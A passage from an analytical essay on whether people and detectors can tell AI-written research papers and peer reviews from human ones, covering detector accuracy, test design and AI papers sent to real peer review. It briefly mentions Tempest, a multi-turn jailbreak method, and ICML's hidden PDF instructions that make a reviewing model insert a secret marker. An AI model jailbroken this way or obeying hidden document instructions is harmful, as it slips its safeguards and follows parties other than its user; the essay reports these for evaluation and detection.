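In *How Short Is Too Short?*, Janga and Zhan (2026) measured how text length affects three detectors that need no training. The best of them, Binoculars, compares how well two language models predict a text. With a cut-off meant to flag 5% of human passages, it caught 10.5% of AI passages at 10 tokens and 59% at 200. Its d′ rose from about 0.3 to 1.7, a bit more than the 4.5-fold increase expected from 20 times as much independent evidence. By their formula, a simpler detector that caught 36% at 200 tokens would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80%, which is far longer than an abstract but well within the length of a paper.

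A cut-off that works for long texts can fail badly for short ones. When Janga and Zhan set the cut-off for the detector Binoculars on 200-token passages and applied it to 10-token ones, it flagged 29% of human passages as AI-written. A score averaged over 10 tokens varies more than one averaged over 200, so more human passages are misclassified by chance. Janga and Zhan recommend using a separate cut-off for each range of lengths and giving no verdict when a text is too short. A reviewer who learnt to judge whole papers might misjudge abstracts for the same reason.

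Other studies also find more errors on short texts, although they didn't vary length alone, so their short and long texts may have differed in other ways. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), the AI texts a detector missed averaged 177 words, and those it caught averaged 243. The human texts it wrongly flagged averaged 221 words, compared with 421 for those it cleared. Jabarian and Imas found that GPTZero struggled with some kinds of passage under 50 words, while Pangram still separated AI from human text well. Desai and colleagues found that models correctly named the human author of 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000, perhaps partly because better-known authors publish longer stories.

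In the game in *Real or Fake Text?*, players read on until they thought a machine was writing, which loosely resembles the experiment Barnett and Besiroglu proposed for measuring the slowdown factor. Players picked the exact sentence where GPT-2 took over 23% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. In rounds that contained any machine text, they stopped on a machine-written sentence 72% of the time. So they often recognised machine writing, but only after reading more than one sentence of it.

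Studies of research text don't show the expected gain from length. Biomedical reviewers had a d′ of 1.5 when they judged ChatGPT's abstracts. If a whole manuscript contained ten times as much equally good evidence, their d′ should rise to almost 5. But the surgeons in Jain's study, described in Ramos's review, read whole manuscripts and had a d′ of only 0.2.

This doesn't prove that length is useless, because the judges and probably the models were different. The surgeons may have resembled the crowd workers, who gained nothing from extra text because they didn't know the signs. They may also have skimmed. Repeated instances of the same habit aren't independent evidence, which could be why even the software in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* stopped improving after a moderate length. The practised freelancers did far better on articles less than half as long, so who read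 the papers probably matters more to a forecast than how long the papers were. An experimenter could test this by asking the same reviewers to judge each paper after reading the abstract and again after reading the full text.

### Payment, warnings and other conditions

Incentives can make a judge read more carefully, which should raise her d′. They can also penalize one kind of mistake more than the other, which only moves her cut-off. Suppose a judge has a d′ of 1.5 and sees equal numbers of AI and human papers. If both mistakes carry the same penalty, her best cut-off gives a hit rate of 77% and a false-alarm rate of 23%. If the penalty for a false accusation is five times the penalty for missing an AI paper, her best cut-off gives a hit rate of 37% and a false-alarm rate of 3%. To a reader who saw only the hit rates, the AI would seem to have become much better at passing, even though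 the judge's d′ had not changed.

Dugan and colleagues compared two ways of rewarding their players, who were students on an artificial intelligence course. One group got a fixed amount of course credit for half an hour's play. The other got credit in proportion to its score, along with the guide to spotting machine text. Both groups saw the right answer after every round, but only the second improved with practice. The correlation between rounds played and score was 0.42 in that group and −0.06 in the other.

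We can't tell how much of this came from the credit and how much from the guide. The second group also played about three times as many rounds per person. It averaged 2.13 points per round, only slightly more than the first group's 1.97. Random guessing would average 1.31.

The scoring also gave some points for a guess slightly after the right sentence but none for a guess before it. Students discovered that they could collect points without effort by always choosing the last option. The researchers deleted 3,694 suspicious answers from 61 of the 241 players. A reward like this pushes judges towards answering "human", which lowers both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.

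As a positive control, the passage in some rounds switched to a completely unrelated news article, which the researchers expected to be trivial to spot. Players averaged only 2.75 points out of 5 on these rounds. They did worse on every model's text, but GPT-2's fluency can't have been the only reason for their low scores, since they also struggled with the control.

Judges can do well without a bonus for accuracy. Russell and colleagues paid a flat $2 per article, and their practised judges were still nearly always right. They also required a paragraph of explanation for every verdict, which helps to ensure that judges read the text. Explaining can help AI judges too. When Desai and colleagues asked GPT-6.1 Sol for its observations as well as its verdict, it improved by more than 10 percentage points at recognising human ideas in AI prose.

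Evidence on training is mixed. Dugan and colleagues describe an experiment by Clark and colleagues in which training raised people's accuracy on GPT-3's text to only about 55%. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts, or at least learn when they can't* (2025) is more encouraging. Recognizing when they can't tell is a useful skill in itself, because experimenters can give less weight to answers they know are guesses.

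People can be much better at detecting AI when they are warned that it may be present. In a study by Kober and colleagues that Ramos reviews, women chatted with a partner who was either a person or an AI. Those who knew beforehand that it might be an AI identified their partner correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who didn't. The study had only 21 participants, so the true difference could be much smaller.

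The warning may have made people look for clues, or it may only have made them more willing to answer "AI". Suppose their ability to tell AI from human, measured as d′, was about 2.1 with or without the warning. With no bias, they would be right 85% of the time. If they hardly considered the possibility of an AI, and gave that answer for only one AI in 25, they would be right about 52% of the time with the same ability. Without separate hit and false-alarm rates, we can't tell which explanation accounts for Kober's result. Under either one, getting AI work past an unsuspecting reader is a different test from getting it past a suspicious one.

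The expected share of AI items matters for a similar reason. A practised judge with a d′ of 3.2 should catch about 95% of AI items if half the items are AI. If she knows that only 5% are, her best strategy catches 75% of them, with a false-alarm rate of 0.6%. A hit rate from a balanced experiment therefore shouldn't be applied to a conference where AI papers are rare. And if judges know the exact number of AI items, they can identify some by elimination, as one of the physicists did.

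Players of the sentence game who took longer over a round scored higher. Because reading times were not assigned at random, this could mean that taking longer helps, or that keen players both take longer and play better.

### The sponsor's interest

A company that sells an AI scientist benefits if experts can't recognise its papers, and one that sells a detector benefits if people can't recognise AI text but software can. Neither has to falsify anything to get a favourable result, because results can depend heavily on the choice of judges or prompts. On the same articles, Russell and colleagues could have reported a d′ of 0.1 or one above 3, depending on whom they hired as judges. Epoch AI could have reported that Pangram misses none of the scientific text or a quarter of it, depending on the prompt.

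Some of the research cited here has ties to companies that make detectors or AI models. Pangram and GPTZero gave Russell and colleagues free access to their detectors. *Frontier models need only one text* has one author at Pangram's developer and another at Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. These ties probably matter little, because Jabarian and Imas, who declare no conflicts of interest, also found that Pangram made the fewest errors. Evaluations of AI research systems rarely have such an independent check, and the developers often choose both the human papers and the raters.

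### Designing a fair test

A fair test of research ability would start with papers based on research the AI system did itself. The organisers should use all of its papers, or a random selection, just as Schwitzgebel and colleagues kept the model's answers without choosing among them. The human papers should match the AI papers in topic and length, and should be unpublished, so that no judge has read them. Papers from before ChatGPT certainly contain no AI text, but their age can reveal that humans wrote them. When Desai and colleagues replaced every year in 190 documents with 2026, the strongest models changed at most four verdicts on either prose or ideas, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash changed 30 of its verdicts on ideas.

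Practised judges rely heavily on style. To control for this, the organisers could have one model rewrite every paper, human and AI alike, and ask the authors or an independent expert to check that the rewrite preserved the content. Any remaining difference between the human and AI papers should then come mostly from the research. If a second group of judges reads the originals, the difference between the two groups' d′ values shows how much style helped judges tell the papers apart.

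The judges should work in the field and use language models regularly. The organisers should choose them by their results on practice papers, because confident people can be very bad at this task. There should be at least five judges, and the organisers should report individual scores as well as the majority vote, because a single judge can have a blind spot like the one o1-pro exposed. A detector and a strong general-purpose model should judge the same papers. If the software can tell the AI papers from the human ones and the judges can't, the papers are distinguishable and the judges missed the signs.

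Each judge would score a paper's quality before hearing anything about AI, since suspecting that an AI wrote it could affect the score. She would then learn that a separate coin toss had decided whether each paper came from the AI or a human, so she couldn't work out one paper's source from her verdicts on the others. She would give her verdict, confidence and reasons, with equal penalties for both kinds of mistake and enough paid time to check a calculation. A separate group could give verdicts after reading the abstract and again after the full paper, to measure how the extra text changes their accuracy.

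Some of the papers should be positive controls, including work by an older, weaker system and fluent papers with a fatal flaw. Someone with no stake in the outcome should choose the papers and judges, and should publish the planned analysis and a prediction beforehand. Schwitzgebel and colleagues had predicted that the Dennett experts would score 80%, so readers could see how far short they fell.

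## AI-generated papers sent to real peer review

Real peer review has some features of a fair test, because referees work in the field, read whole papers and score AI papers alongside human ones. Several developers have therefore submitted papers by their AI systems to conferences and workshops. They always announce how many papers were accepted, but it is often hard to find out how many the system wrote or who chose which ones to submit.

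### One paper out of three

The AI Scientist has the best-documented record in peer review. Researchers at the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities built it to carry out a whole machine learning project, from hypothesis through code and experiments to finished paper. Yamada, Lange and colleagues tested its second version at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the field's three leading conferences (*The AI Scientist-v2*, 2025).

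They chose a workshop, a smaller meeting alongside the main conference where people mostly present preliminary work. It was called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" and welcomed reports of failed ideas. It accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference.

The team's three papers were among 43 that the workshop reviewed. One scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, above the acceptance threshold and in the top 45% of submissions. The other two scored below the threshold. The team had agreed beforehand to withdraw any AI paper that succeeded, so the organisers never did the meta-review, in which they make the final decision. They told the team that they would in all likelihood have accepted the paper. Sakana AI concedes in *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) that the organisers could still have rejected it.

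Reviewers knew that some submissions were AI-generated, but not which ones, and they could opt out of reviewing such papers. The warning probably made them more suspicious, which would make the test harder for the AI papers, but the opt-out may have removed the reviewers most hostile to them, which would make it easier. Yamada and colleagues also write that reviewers learnt of the experiment only after the review, which seems to contradict the warning unless they mean that reviewers learnt the details only then.

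Humans chose which papers to submit but did not edit them. The system first proposed about 20 ideas, then about 20 more when the team asked for practical applications. The team picked three, ran each through the whole process several times, and submitted the best manuscript for each idea. Yamada and colleagues compare this to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to send out. They don't report how many manuscripts they rejected. They say they wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one paper that passed review, not how often it would.

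*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, the team's March 2026 paper in Nature, lists correct implementation of the idea in code as one criterion for selection. A reviewer who has only the manuscript can't check this, so the team had already screened out a kind of failure that reviewers would probably have missed. The paper also lists incorrect implementations among the system's common faults.

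The successful paper tested a way of training neural networks to handle new combinations of familiar parts. The method penalised the network when its representation of the input changed a lot from one step to the next. On made-up arithmetic problems, the penalty did not significantly improve performance and sometimes made it worse. The reviewers liked the paper's clear account of a negative result.

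When the team examined the paper and its code, they found more serious problems than the reviewers had found. The training and test data overlapped by about 57%, so the test partly measured memorization, although the paper was about handling new combinations. One caption misinterpreted a graph, and another graph contradicted a claim in the text. The paper also credited the LSTM, a type of network that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, to a 2016 textbook.

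The team also warned that the unclear description could lead readers to think the penalty applied to the network's hidden state, when it applied to the representation of the input. One of the two reviewers whose reviews they published made this mistake. That reviewer gave the paper a 7, the highest of the three scores, and was "confident but not absolutely certain" of the assessment. The other gave it a 6, with a confidence rating that meant the reviewer had quite likely not understood central parts of the paper.

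The team judged this paper good enough for a workshop, but none of the three good enough for the main conference. Jeff Clune, one of the senior researchers, called the system's papers "okay but not great" in Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist who was not involved, said that a mediocre graduate student could also get one paper in three into a venue that accepts 70%.

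If anything, she was generous. Someone who submits three papers, each with a 70% chance of acceptance, will get at least two accepted 78% of the time. But three papers are far too few to establish a success rate. With one success in three, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 91%.

### What an acceptance measures

Acceptance depends on the competition and the venue's theme as well as the science. One of the workshop's reviewers praised the AI paper for fitting the theme of failed ideas, which suits a system that often produces them. Sakana AI rightly replies that science needs places to publish negative results, but a main conference would usually expect the method to work.

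Bayes' rule also limits how much evidence an acceptance can provide. An acceptance multiplies the odds that a system writes better papers than the typical author by at most 1.4 at a workshop that accepts 70% of submissions, and by at most 5 at a conference that accepts 20%.

Luck also plays a large part in which papers get accepted, even at the best venues. NeurIPS, another of the three leading machine learning conferences, measured this in 2014 and 2021 by sending some submissions to two independent committees. The committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of the papers, and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

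*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* gives more detailed figures for 2021, when about a tenth of submissions went to two committees. If one committee's decisions are treated as correct, the other rejected 52% of the papers it should have accepted and accepted 17% of those it should have rejected. So when one committee accepted a paper, the odds that the other would accept it too rose by a factor of about 2.8 (48% divided by 17%), and the probability rose from a little under 30% to about 50%.

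These experiments measured agreement between two committees, which can agree and both be wrong. Neither committee would have noticed that the AI Scientist's training and test data overlapped, because the overlap was visible only in the code.

### Selective submission

A developer can overcome bad luck by submitting more papers. If each paper has a chance p of acceptance and the decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of n papers gets in is

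1 − (1 − p)^n

If each submission has a 30% chance of acceptance, the chance of at least one acceptance is 66% with three submissions and 97% with ten. Papers by one system probably share some weaknesses, which would lower these chances a little. Ten attempts are cheap, since Clune estimated that the AI Scientist's successful paper cost around $140 and took 15 hours. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) cites an estimate of $15 per paper for the AI Scientist framework.

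An acceptance can count for or against an AI system, depending on how many other papers the developer submitted and how they fared. Suppose each paper has a 30% chance of acceptance if it comes from a good system and a 10% chance if it comes from a poor one. If a developer submits one paper and it gets in, the odds that the system is the good one triple. If the developer submits ten and announces only that at least one got in, the odds rise by a factor of just 1.5, because the poor system would also manage this 65% of the time. If exactly one of the ten got in, the odds fall to about a third of their starting value, since the poor system would be expected to get one in ten accepted.

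Developers can also choose which papers to submit. Suppose only 5% of a system's manuscripts were good enough for a conference, but its developers could recognise them. A batch of 20 manuscripts would have a 64% chance of containing at least one good paper. If the developers submitted only good papers, every submission would succeed, and outsiders might credit the system with the developers' judgement.

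Intology announced in *zochi publishes a paper* that a paper by its AI system, Zochi, had been accepted to the main proceedings of the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the leading conference on language processing. The paper presents Tempest, an automated method for getting chatbots to break their safety rules over several turns of conversation. Its meta-review score put it in the top 8.2% of submissions.

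ACL is much more selective than a workshop. According to the conference proceedings, ACL (2025), the main conference accepted 1,700 of more than 8,300 submissions, about 20%. On that basis, Zochi's acceptance is stronger evidence than the AI Scientist's, but humans also did more of the work. They supplied the general topic of new jailbreaking methods, made the figures, fixed formatting and writing errors, and checked all the results and code before submission. They also wrote the rebuttal, in which authors answer the reviewers' criticisms and try to change their minds. The AI Scientist's paper had no such help with its figures or text, which contained some of its errors.

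Intology says it submitted only one paper because this contribution seemed valuable enough to warrant review, so somebody must have judged the paper first. The company doesn't say how many other papers Zochi had written or how many of them were rejected. An earlier version of Tempest had also been accepted at an ICLR workshop, so the paper had been through one round of peer review before ACL's referees saw it.

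Other companies reported workshop successes in the same year. According to R&D World, the company Autoscience got three of four papers by its system Carl into ICLR workshops. Autoscience reported that humans made only minor edits to the citations and formatting of one full-length paper. Sakana AI objects that another group's papers, which it doesn't name, went to a track for "Tiny Papers" that aims to be inclusive. Humans had written the related-work section, and the track accepted the papers even though reviewers, on average, recommended rejecting them.

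### A conference for AI authors

Agents4Science was more open about how many papers it received. Researchers from Stanford University and the company Together AI held this online conference in October 2025 and required an AI system to be the first author of every paper. Humans could be co-authors, and they had to declare how much of each stage the AI had done. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports 315 submissions, of which 253 were complete.

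Three language models reviewed all 253 complete submissions and scored them from 1 to 6. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4 went to a human expert, who didn't see the AI reviews. The organisers then accepted 48 papers, 19% of the complete submissions and 61% of those an expert read.

The 19% acceptance rate is close to ACL's, but the two can't be compared directly because the submissions didn't compete with ordinary human papers, and no human expert reviewed the other 174 papers. The result depends on how reliable the AI reviewers were, and their scores differed a lot. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an average score of 4.2, while GPT-5 gave 2.3.

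According to the authors' declarations, AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage, from the hypothesis to the writing, in 23.3% of the complete submissions and 14.9% of the accepted papers. About seven of the 59 papers in this group were accepted, or 12%, compared with 21% of the papers with more human involvement. Human help may have improved the papers, as Bianchi and colleagues suggest, though a difference of this size could be due to chance.

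The declarations could also have affected the scores. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found that every AI reviewer it tested penalised a statement that AI had done all the work, but found no evidence of a penalty for AI assistance. If the reviewers at Agents4Science read the declarations, they may have marked down the most autonomous papers because of them. One advantage of the AI Scientist's test is that it avoided this problem by hiding the author.

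The organisers also checked the references and flagged at least one as possibly invented in about 56% of the submissions. Agents4Science's *Paper Submissions* page lists rejected papers as well as accepted ones, along with reviews, declarations and code audits, whereas few developers publish their failures in this way.

| Case | Venue's acceptance rate | Manuscripts written | Submitted | Succeeded | Human involvement |
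|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2, ICLR workshop | 70% | Several for each of 3 ideas, total not reported | 3 | 1, by its scores | Chose the ideas and manuscripts, checked the code |
| Zochi, ACL main conference | About 20% | Not reported | 1 | 1 | Gave the topic, made figures, checked results and code, wrote the rebuttal |
| Agents4Science | 19% | Not reported | 253 complete | 48 | Varied, declared by the authors |

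### Since then

By 2026, some developers claimed that their systems had reached main-conference standard, but not always on the basis of real peer review. *ScientistTwo* (2026) reports that papers by its system scored higher, on average, than papers accepted at ICLR 2026 and NeurIPS 2025. The scores came from two automated reviewers rating the papers blind, so they can't show what a conference would have decided. The comparison included only five accepted papers from ICLR 2026. The system also started from the problems and code of accepted human papers, so humans had already found questions worth asking.

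Conferences have also made the test harder to repeat. Yanan Sui, the senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, told Scientific American that the main conference doesn't allow purely AI-written papers and that authors must state how they used AI. He admitted that conferences usually can't detect AI contributions reliably. Someone could secretly submit a purely AI-written paper, but outsiders would learn of it only if the author disclosed it, and an author whose paper was rejected would have little reason to do so.

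The machine learning journal TMLR has brought back a little of the questioning that Turing wanted. According to 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), a Chinese report on the journal, an editor questioned people who had submitted suspected AI-written papers. They couldn't answer basic questions, such as what a symbol stands for or which part of the paper supports a claim in the abstract. These questions test the people who submitted the paper, and a capable AI system might have answered them easily.

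### What referees have time to check

Verma (2026) points out in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that referees mostly review for free and that many are graduate students or other early-career researchers. The AAAI conference on artificial intelligence received nearly 29,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before. It tripled its programme committee to 28,000 people, many of whom were presumably new to the job.

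A careful referee gains little from spending another day on a paper. If she misses an error, few people will know that she was the one who missed it, because reviews are usually anonymous. She is also not responsible for finding out whether an AI wrote the paper. The NeurIPS review form asks for scores on soundness, presentation and contribution, which a referee can give without rerunning the code or looking up every reference.

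Referees also miss invented references. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers that cited nonexistent works at three language processing conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, in 2024 and 2025. Half were at the most recent conference, EMNLP 2025, which accepted more than 100 of them for its main conference or its secondary Findings collection. Anyone who searched for the titles could have caught these errors. As with SCIgen, though, we don't know how many similar papers the referees rejected, so we can't calculate a pass rate. A false reference also doesn't prove that the research is bad, and humans may have done most of the research.

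Some referees also use AI in their reviews. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports an experiment at ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference, where some reviewers were banned from using language models and others were allowed limited help from them. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of respondents under the ban admitted using one anyway. The policy had almost no effect on scores or decisions, which is reassuring, but because many people broke the rules, the experiment doesn't show what would happen if nobody used AI. When an AI-written paper passes peer review, a reviewer's use of AI may therefore be part of the reason.

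Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 230 publications and records in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* and concluded that trustworthy evaluation is now the bottleneck, because papers have become easy to write but remain hard to check. If referees have less time for each paper, more poor papers will get through, and an acceptance will be weaker evidence of an AI system's capability. A system could then appear to improve from year to year only because referees were reviewing less carefully.

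### When good writing stops helping

A busy referee may use the quality of the writing as a shortcut for judging a paper. In *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Science, 2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues tested whether this still works. They collected about two million preprints (papers that authors post online, often before peer review) from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, from 2018 to June 2024. To estimate which authors had used a language model, they compared the words in each abstract with those in human abstracts from before 2023 and in versions of those human abstracts rewritten by GPT-3.5.

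They measured writing complexity by sentence and word length, and treated publication in a peer-reviewed venue as a sign of quality. Among papers without signs of AI help, those with more complex writing were more likely to be published, but among AI-assisted papers, those with more complex writing were less likely to be. The same reversal appeared with promotional language, and with referees' scores for all 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024.

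Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that polished AI prose often hides weak research. But it can't have misled the referees in this study much, because the study used their verdicts to measure quality. If complex AI prose had fooled them completely, those papers would have scored higher. The result is therefore better evidence that readers can no longer judge a paper by its style than that referees judge papers this way.

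The study has other limitations. Authors choose whether to use AI, so those who do may differ in other ways from those who don't. The detector was applied only to abstracts and probably missed authors who edited the AI's text heavily. The data also end before reasoning models were released. The study does show why referees are under pressure. Authors who adopted AI went on to post about 36% more papers on arXiv than similar authors who didn't, and 53% and 60% more on the other two repositories.

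The economists Robert Novy-Marx and Mihail Velikov took this much further. They searched company accounts for patterns that predict which shares will do well, starting with more than 30,000 candidates and keeping 95 that passed strict statistical tests. Software turned each result into a standard report, and a language model named the pattern, proposed a theory to explain it and wrote the rest of a finance paper. In the first version of the study, *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship* (2025), the model wrote three papers for each pattern. In the later version, *Artificial Intelligence–Powered (Finance) Scholarship* (2026), it wrote four, producing 380 papers in roughly 12 hours.

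The study's most quotable claim comes from the headline of a Penn State press release, *AI can mass-produce finance research papers indistinguishable from human work*. In the text below it, the wording is "nearly indistinguishable". The release describes no experiment in which anyone tried to tell the papers from human work, and it mentions no blinded judges, matching set of human papers or journal submissions. Without a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, "indistinguishable" only describes how the papers look.

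The patterns in the study's data were real in the sense that they had passed the tests, and humans had designed the search that found them. The model then wrote four papers about each pattern, each with a different theory. Inventing a hypothesis after seeing the results and presenting it as if it had come first is known as HARKing, and Novy-Marx and Velikov warn that AI could do it on an industrial scale. Some of the citations supporting the theories were made up. A referee who received only one of the four papers could not know that the model had written three others explaining the same pattern differently.

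### The developers' case

The AI Scientist's developers call real peer review perhaps the "ultimate and fairest test" of their system, because it holds AI papers to the same standard as human ones. They have a good case. In most of the controlled studies, a model wrote an abstract for research that humans had already done. The AI Scientist had to come up with an idea, write working code, run the experiments and report the results, and a failure at any stage could have ruined the paper. Its referees also read the paper and discussed its contents, which whoever accepted the first SCIgen paper did not do. In 2020, few people would have expected a program to manage this.

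The warning, the opt-out and the missing meta-review changed the process somewhat, but they probably matter less than the choice of manuscripts. The developers argue that selection only saved money, since the same papers would have existed without it, along with others. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks humans wrote the paper, but predicting the quality of the system's next paper requires knowing the average quality of everything it writes.

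They also argue that the trend matters more than the first success. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* reports that papers written with newer models get higher scores from an automated reviewer, which the developers built and checked against real ICLR decisions. In its announcement of the Nature paper, Sakana AI predicts that the system will improve as models do, since machine learning methods that barely work at first have often surpassed humans within a few years. The models used for the 2025 workshop paper are now far out of date, so its flaws are a poor guide to what current systems can do.

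To find out, someone would have to test an unselected sample of a current system's papers. Yamada and colleagues didn't want to submit all of theirs for review because unpaid referees would have had to read them.

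## AI-written peer reviews

Reviewing a paper is a research skill. A good reviewer notices when the data don't support the conclusion, knows what other people have already done, and can judge whether the result matters. Researchers can test AI reviewers much as they test AI authors, by asking whether people can tell an AI's review from a human's and whether the review is good. Most reviews also include a score, which researchers can compare with other reviewers' scores and with the final decision.

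The answers also affect how much to trust claims about AI-written papers, because some developers use AI reviews as evidence that their systems do good research.

### How many reviews AI writes

The best-known estimate comes from *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025). ICLR makes its reviews public, and in November 2025, after authors complained about reviews that looked AI-written, Emi ran his company's detector, EditLens, on the roughly 76,000 reviews for the 2026 conference. EditLens sorts texts into five categories, from fully human-written through light, medium and heavy AI editing to fully AI-generated. It classified 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and detected some AI involvement in more than half of all reviews.

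As a check, Emi ran EditLens on the ICLR 2022 reviews, which people wrote before ChatGPT existed, and it labelled none of them fully AI-generated. So the 21% probably contains very few purely human reviews. But the check didn't cover reviews that a person wrote and a chatbot then polished. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot polish old human reviews for *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, and Pangram's detector labelled 3.1% of the polished reviews as AI. They warn that the 21% probably includes reviews that people partly wrote.

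Polishing alone can't change the estimate much. Even if every reviewer who wrote their own review had a chatbot polish it, correcting for a 3.1% error rate would lower the estimate only to about 19%. A harder case is a reviewer who reads the paper, notes a few criticisms and asks a model to write them up. When Saha and colleagues simulated this, the model expanded notes of about 160 words into reviews of about 680. The model writes nearly all the wording of such a review, but the main criticisms come from the reviewer.

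The 21% is therefore a better estimate of how many reviewers let AI write the review than of how many let it judge the paper. Emi thinks many did let it judge the paper, because reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores. He argues that if reviewers had only used AI to reword their own opinions, the average scores should have been equal. He may be right, but the scores could also be higher because generous or hurried reviewers are more likely to use AI.

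In 2026 the machine learning conference ICML hid instructions in the PDFs it sent to reviewers, so that a model reading the file would put a secret marker in its review. The organisers found that about 1% of all reviews broke a ban on AI that the reviewers had agreed to, according to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026). The true share was probably higher, since hidden instructions reveal AI use only if the reviewer gives the model the file and leaves the marker in.

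Baumann and colleagues also searched the 159,775 comments that authors posted about the 2026 ICLR submissions and found 58 cases in which an author alleged that a specific review was AI-generated. EditLens had labelled 50 of the 58 reviews (86.2%) fully AI-generated and only two (3.4%) fully human. For the 50, authors often had concrete evidence, such as invented citations, and one reviewer admitted using ChatGPT, but for the other eight they had only vague suspicions.

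If the detector is accurate, authors were usually right when they accused a reviewer of using AI. But the 86.2% figure covers only the reviews that drew accusations, so it doesn't show what share of AI reviews authors recognised. Authors made public accusations about only 50 (0.3%) of the 15,899 reviews that EditLens labelled fully AI-generated. They may have recognised thousands more and kept quiet because it is risky to accuse someone who is still scoring the paper, or they may have believed that humans wrote nearly all of them. To find out, someone would have to ask authors whether they thought each review they received was AI-generated.

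The accusations may not be an independent check on the detector either. Pangram had put its label for every review online, so some authors may have seen the labels for the reviews they received before complaining.

### Finding faults and ranking papers

A review that passes as human may still be useless. Baumann and colleagues tested how well review scores predict whether ICLR will accept a paper, which is one measure of usefulness. They used the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher average score than a randomly chosen rejected one, so guessing would give 0.5. On the 8,015 papers with at least one human review and one AI review, the AUC was 0.82 for human scores and 0.71 for AI scores.

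Part of this gap comes from the number of reviews. ICLR papers had about four reviews on average, and most weren't AI-generated, so a typical paper in this comparison had more human scores to average, and averaging removes some of the noise. On the 1,850 papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the AUC was 0.80 for human reviews and 0.75 for AI-generated ones.

Reviewers' scores also influence the decisions they are meant to predict, because the area chair, who recommends whether to accept the paper, reads all the reviews. Suppose all four reviewers of every paper picked their scores at random, and the chairs accepted the 30% of papers with the highest averages. The average of any three of those scores would then have an AUC of about 0.9, and the fourth score alone would have an AUC above 0.7, even though the scores had nothing to do with the papers' quality. The AUC therefore depends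 on how much a reviewer influenced the decision as well as how well they judged the paper. If the chairs ignored reviews that looked AI-written, that would have lowered the AUC of the AI scores, however good the reviews were.

The 2026 decisions may also be an unusually poor standard. ICLR (2026) reports that someone leaked the identities of many authors, reviewers and area chairs midway through the discussion period, which led to threats and attempts at collusion.

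Baumann and colleagues avoided the problem of influence in a smaller experiment by having GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 60 papers after the fact. The models gave higher scores than the human reviewers, averaging 7.3 and 6.1 compared with 4.3. An AI's score predicted a human reviewer's score about as well as another human's did, though neither predicted it well. The correlation was 0.15 between AI and human scores and 0.14 between two humans' scores on the same papers.

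The two models agreed with each other far more, with a correlation of 0.49. This is a problem if a conference wants several opinions, because a second AI review will tend to repeat the first one's mistakes. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) describes a larger study by Wei and colleagues, who had eight models review 1,404 conference submissions. The panel agreed with independent human ratings about as well as two or three human reviewers would. All eight reviews together still left out 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers raised.

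AI reviews did much better at the 2026 AAAI conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which each of 22,977 papers got one AI review costing less than $1. The system examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluation, correctness and significance in separate steps. It could run code and search the web, and it checked its draft for unsupported claims. The conference labelled each review as AI-written and posted it alongside at least two human reviews. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations.

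An optional survey of authors and committee members then drew 5,834 responses. Respondents rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria. On a scale from −2 to 2, the AI reviews were ahead by 0.67 for finding technical errors, 0.61 for raising points that people hadn't considered, and 0.49 for suggesting improvements to the research design. But respondents also found the AI reviews more likely to exaggerate minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own. In written comments, they most often complained that the AI was bad at judging a paper's novelty and importance.

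Everyone knew which review was the AI's, so the ratings weren't blind. People with strong opinions about AI reviewing may also have been more likely to respond. Authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews, so any resentment authors feel toward reviewers would mostly have lowered the ratings of human reviews. Authors may also have resented the AI reviews less because those reviews gave no scores and couldn't be blamed for a rejection.

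In a test that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of AI, Biswas and colleagues also planted 783 errors in copies of published papers. The system's reviews mentioned 64% of them, compared with 43% for reviews from a single prompt. The system found 76% of the correctness errors but only 45% of the significance errors, which fits the complaint in the survey. The test doesn't measure how often the system reports errors that aren't there.

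The ICLR and AAAI results can both be true because finding faults and ranking papers are different tasks. A reviewer may correctly point out a wrong sign in an equation and a missing comparison, and still not know whether the paper deserves one of the limited places. Since most papers have some faults, a list of them may not help much with that decision. The AAAI survey mainly covered faults and suggestions, while ICLR's decisions also depend on novelty and importance. The AI reviews probably also differed in quality, since AAAI used a system built for the purpose, whereas some ICLR reviewers may just have pasted the paper into a chatbot.

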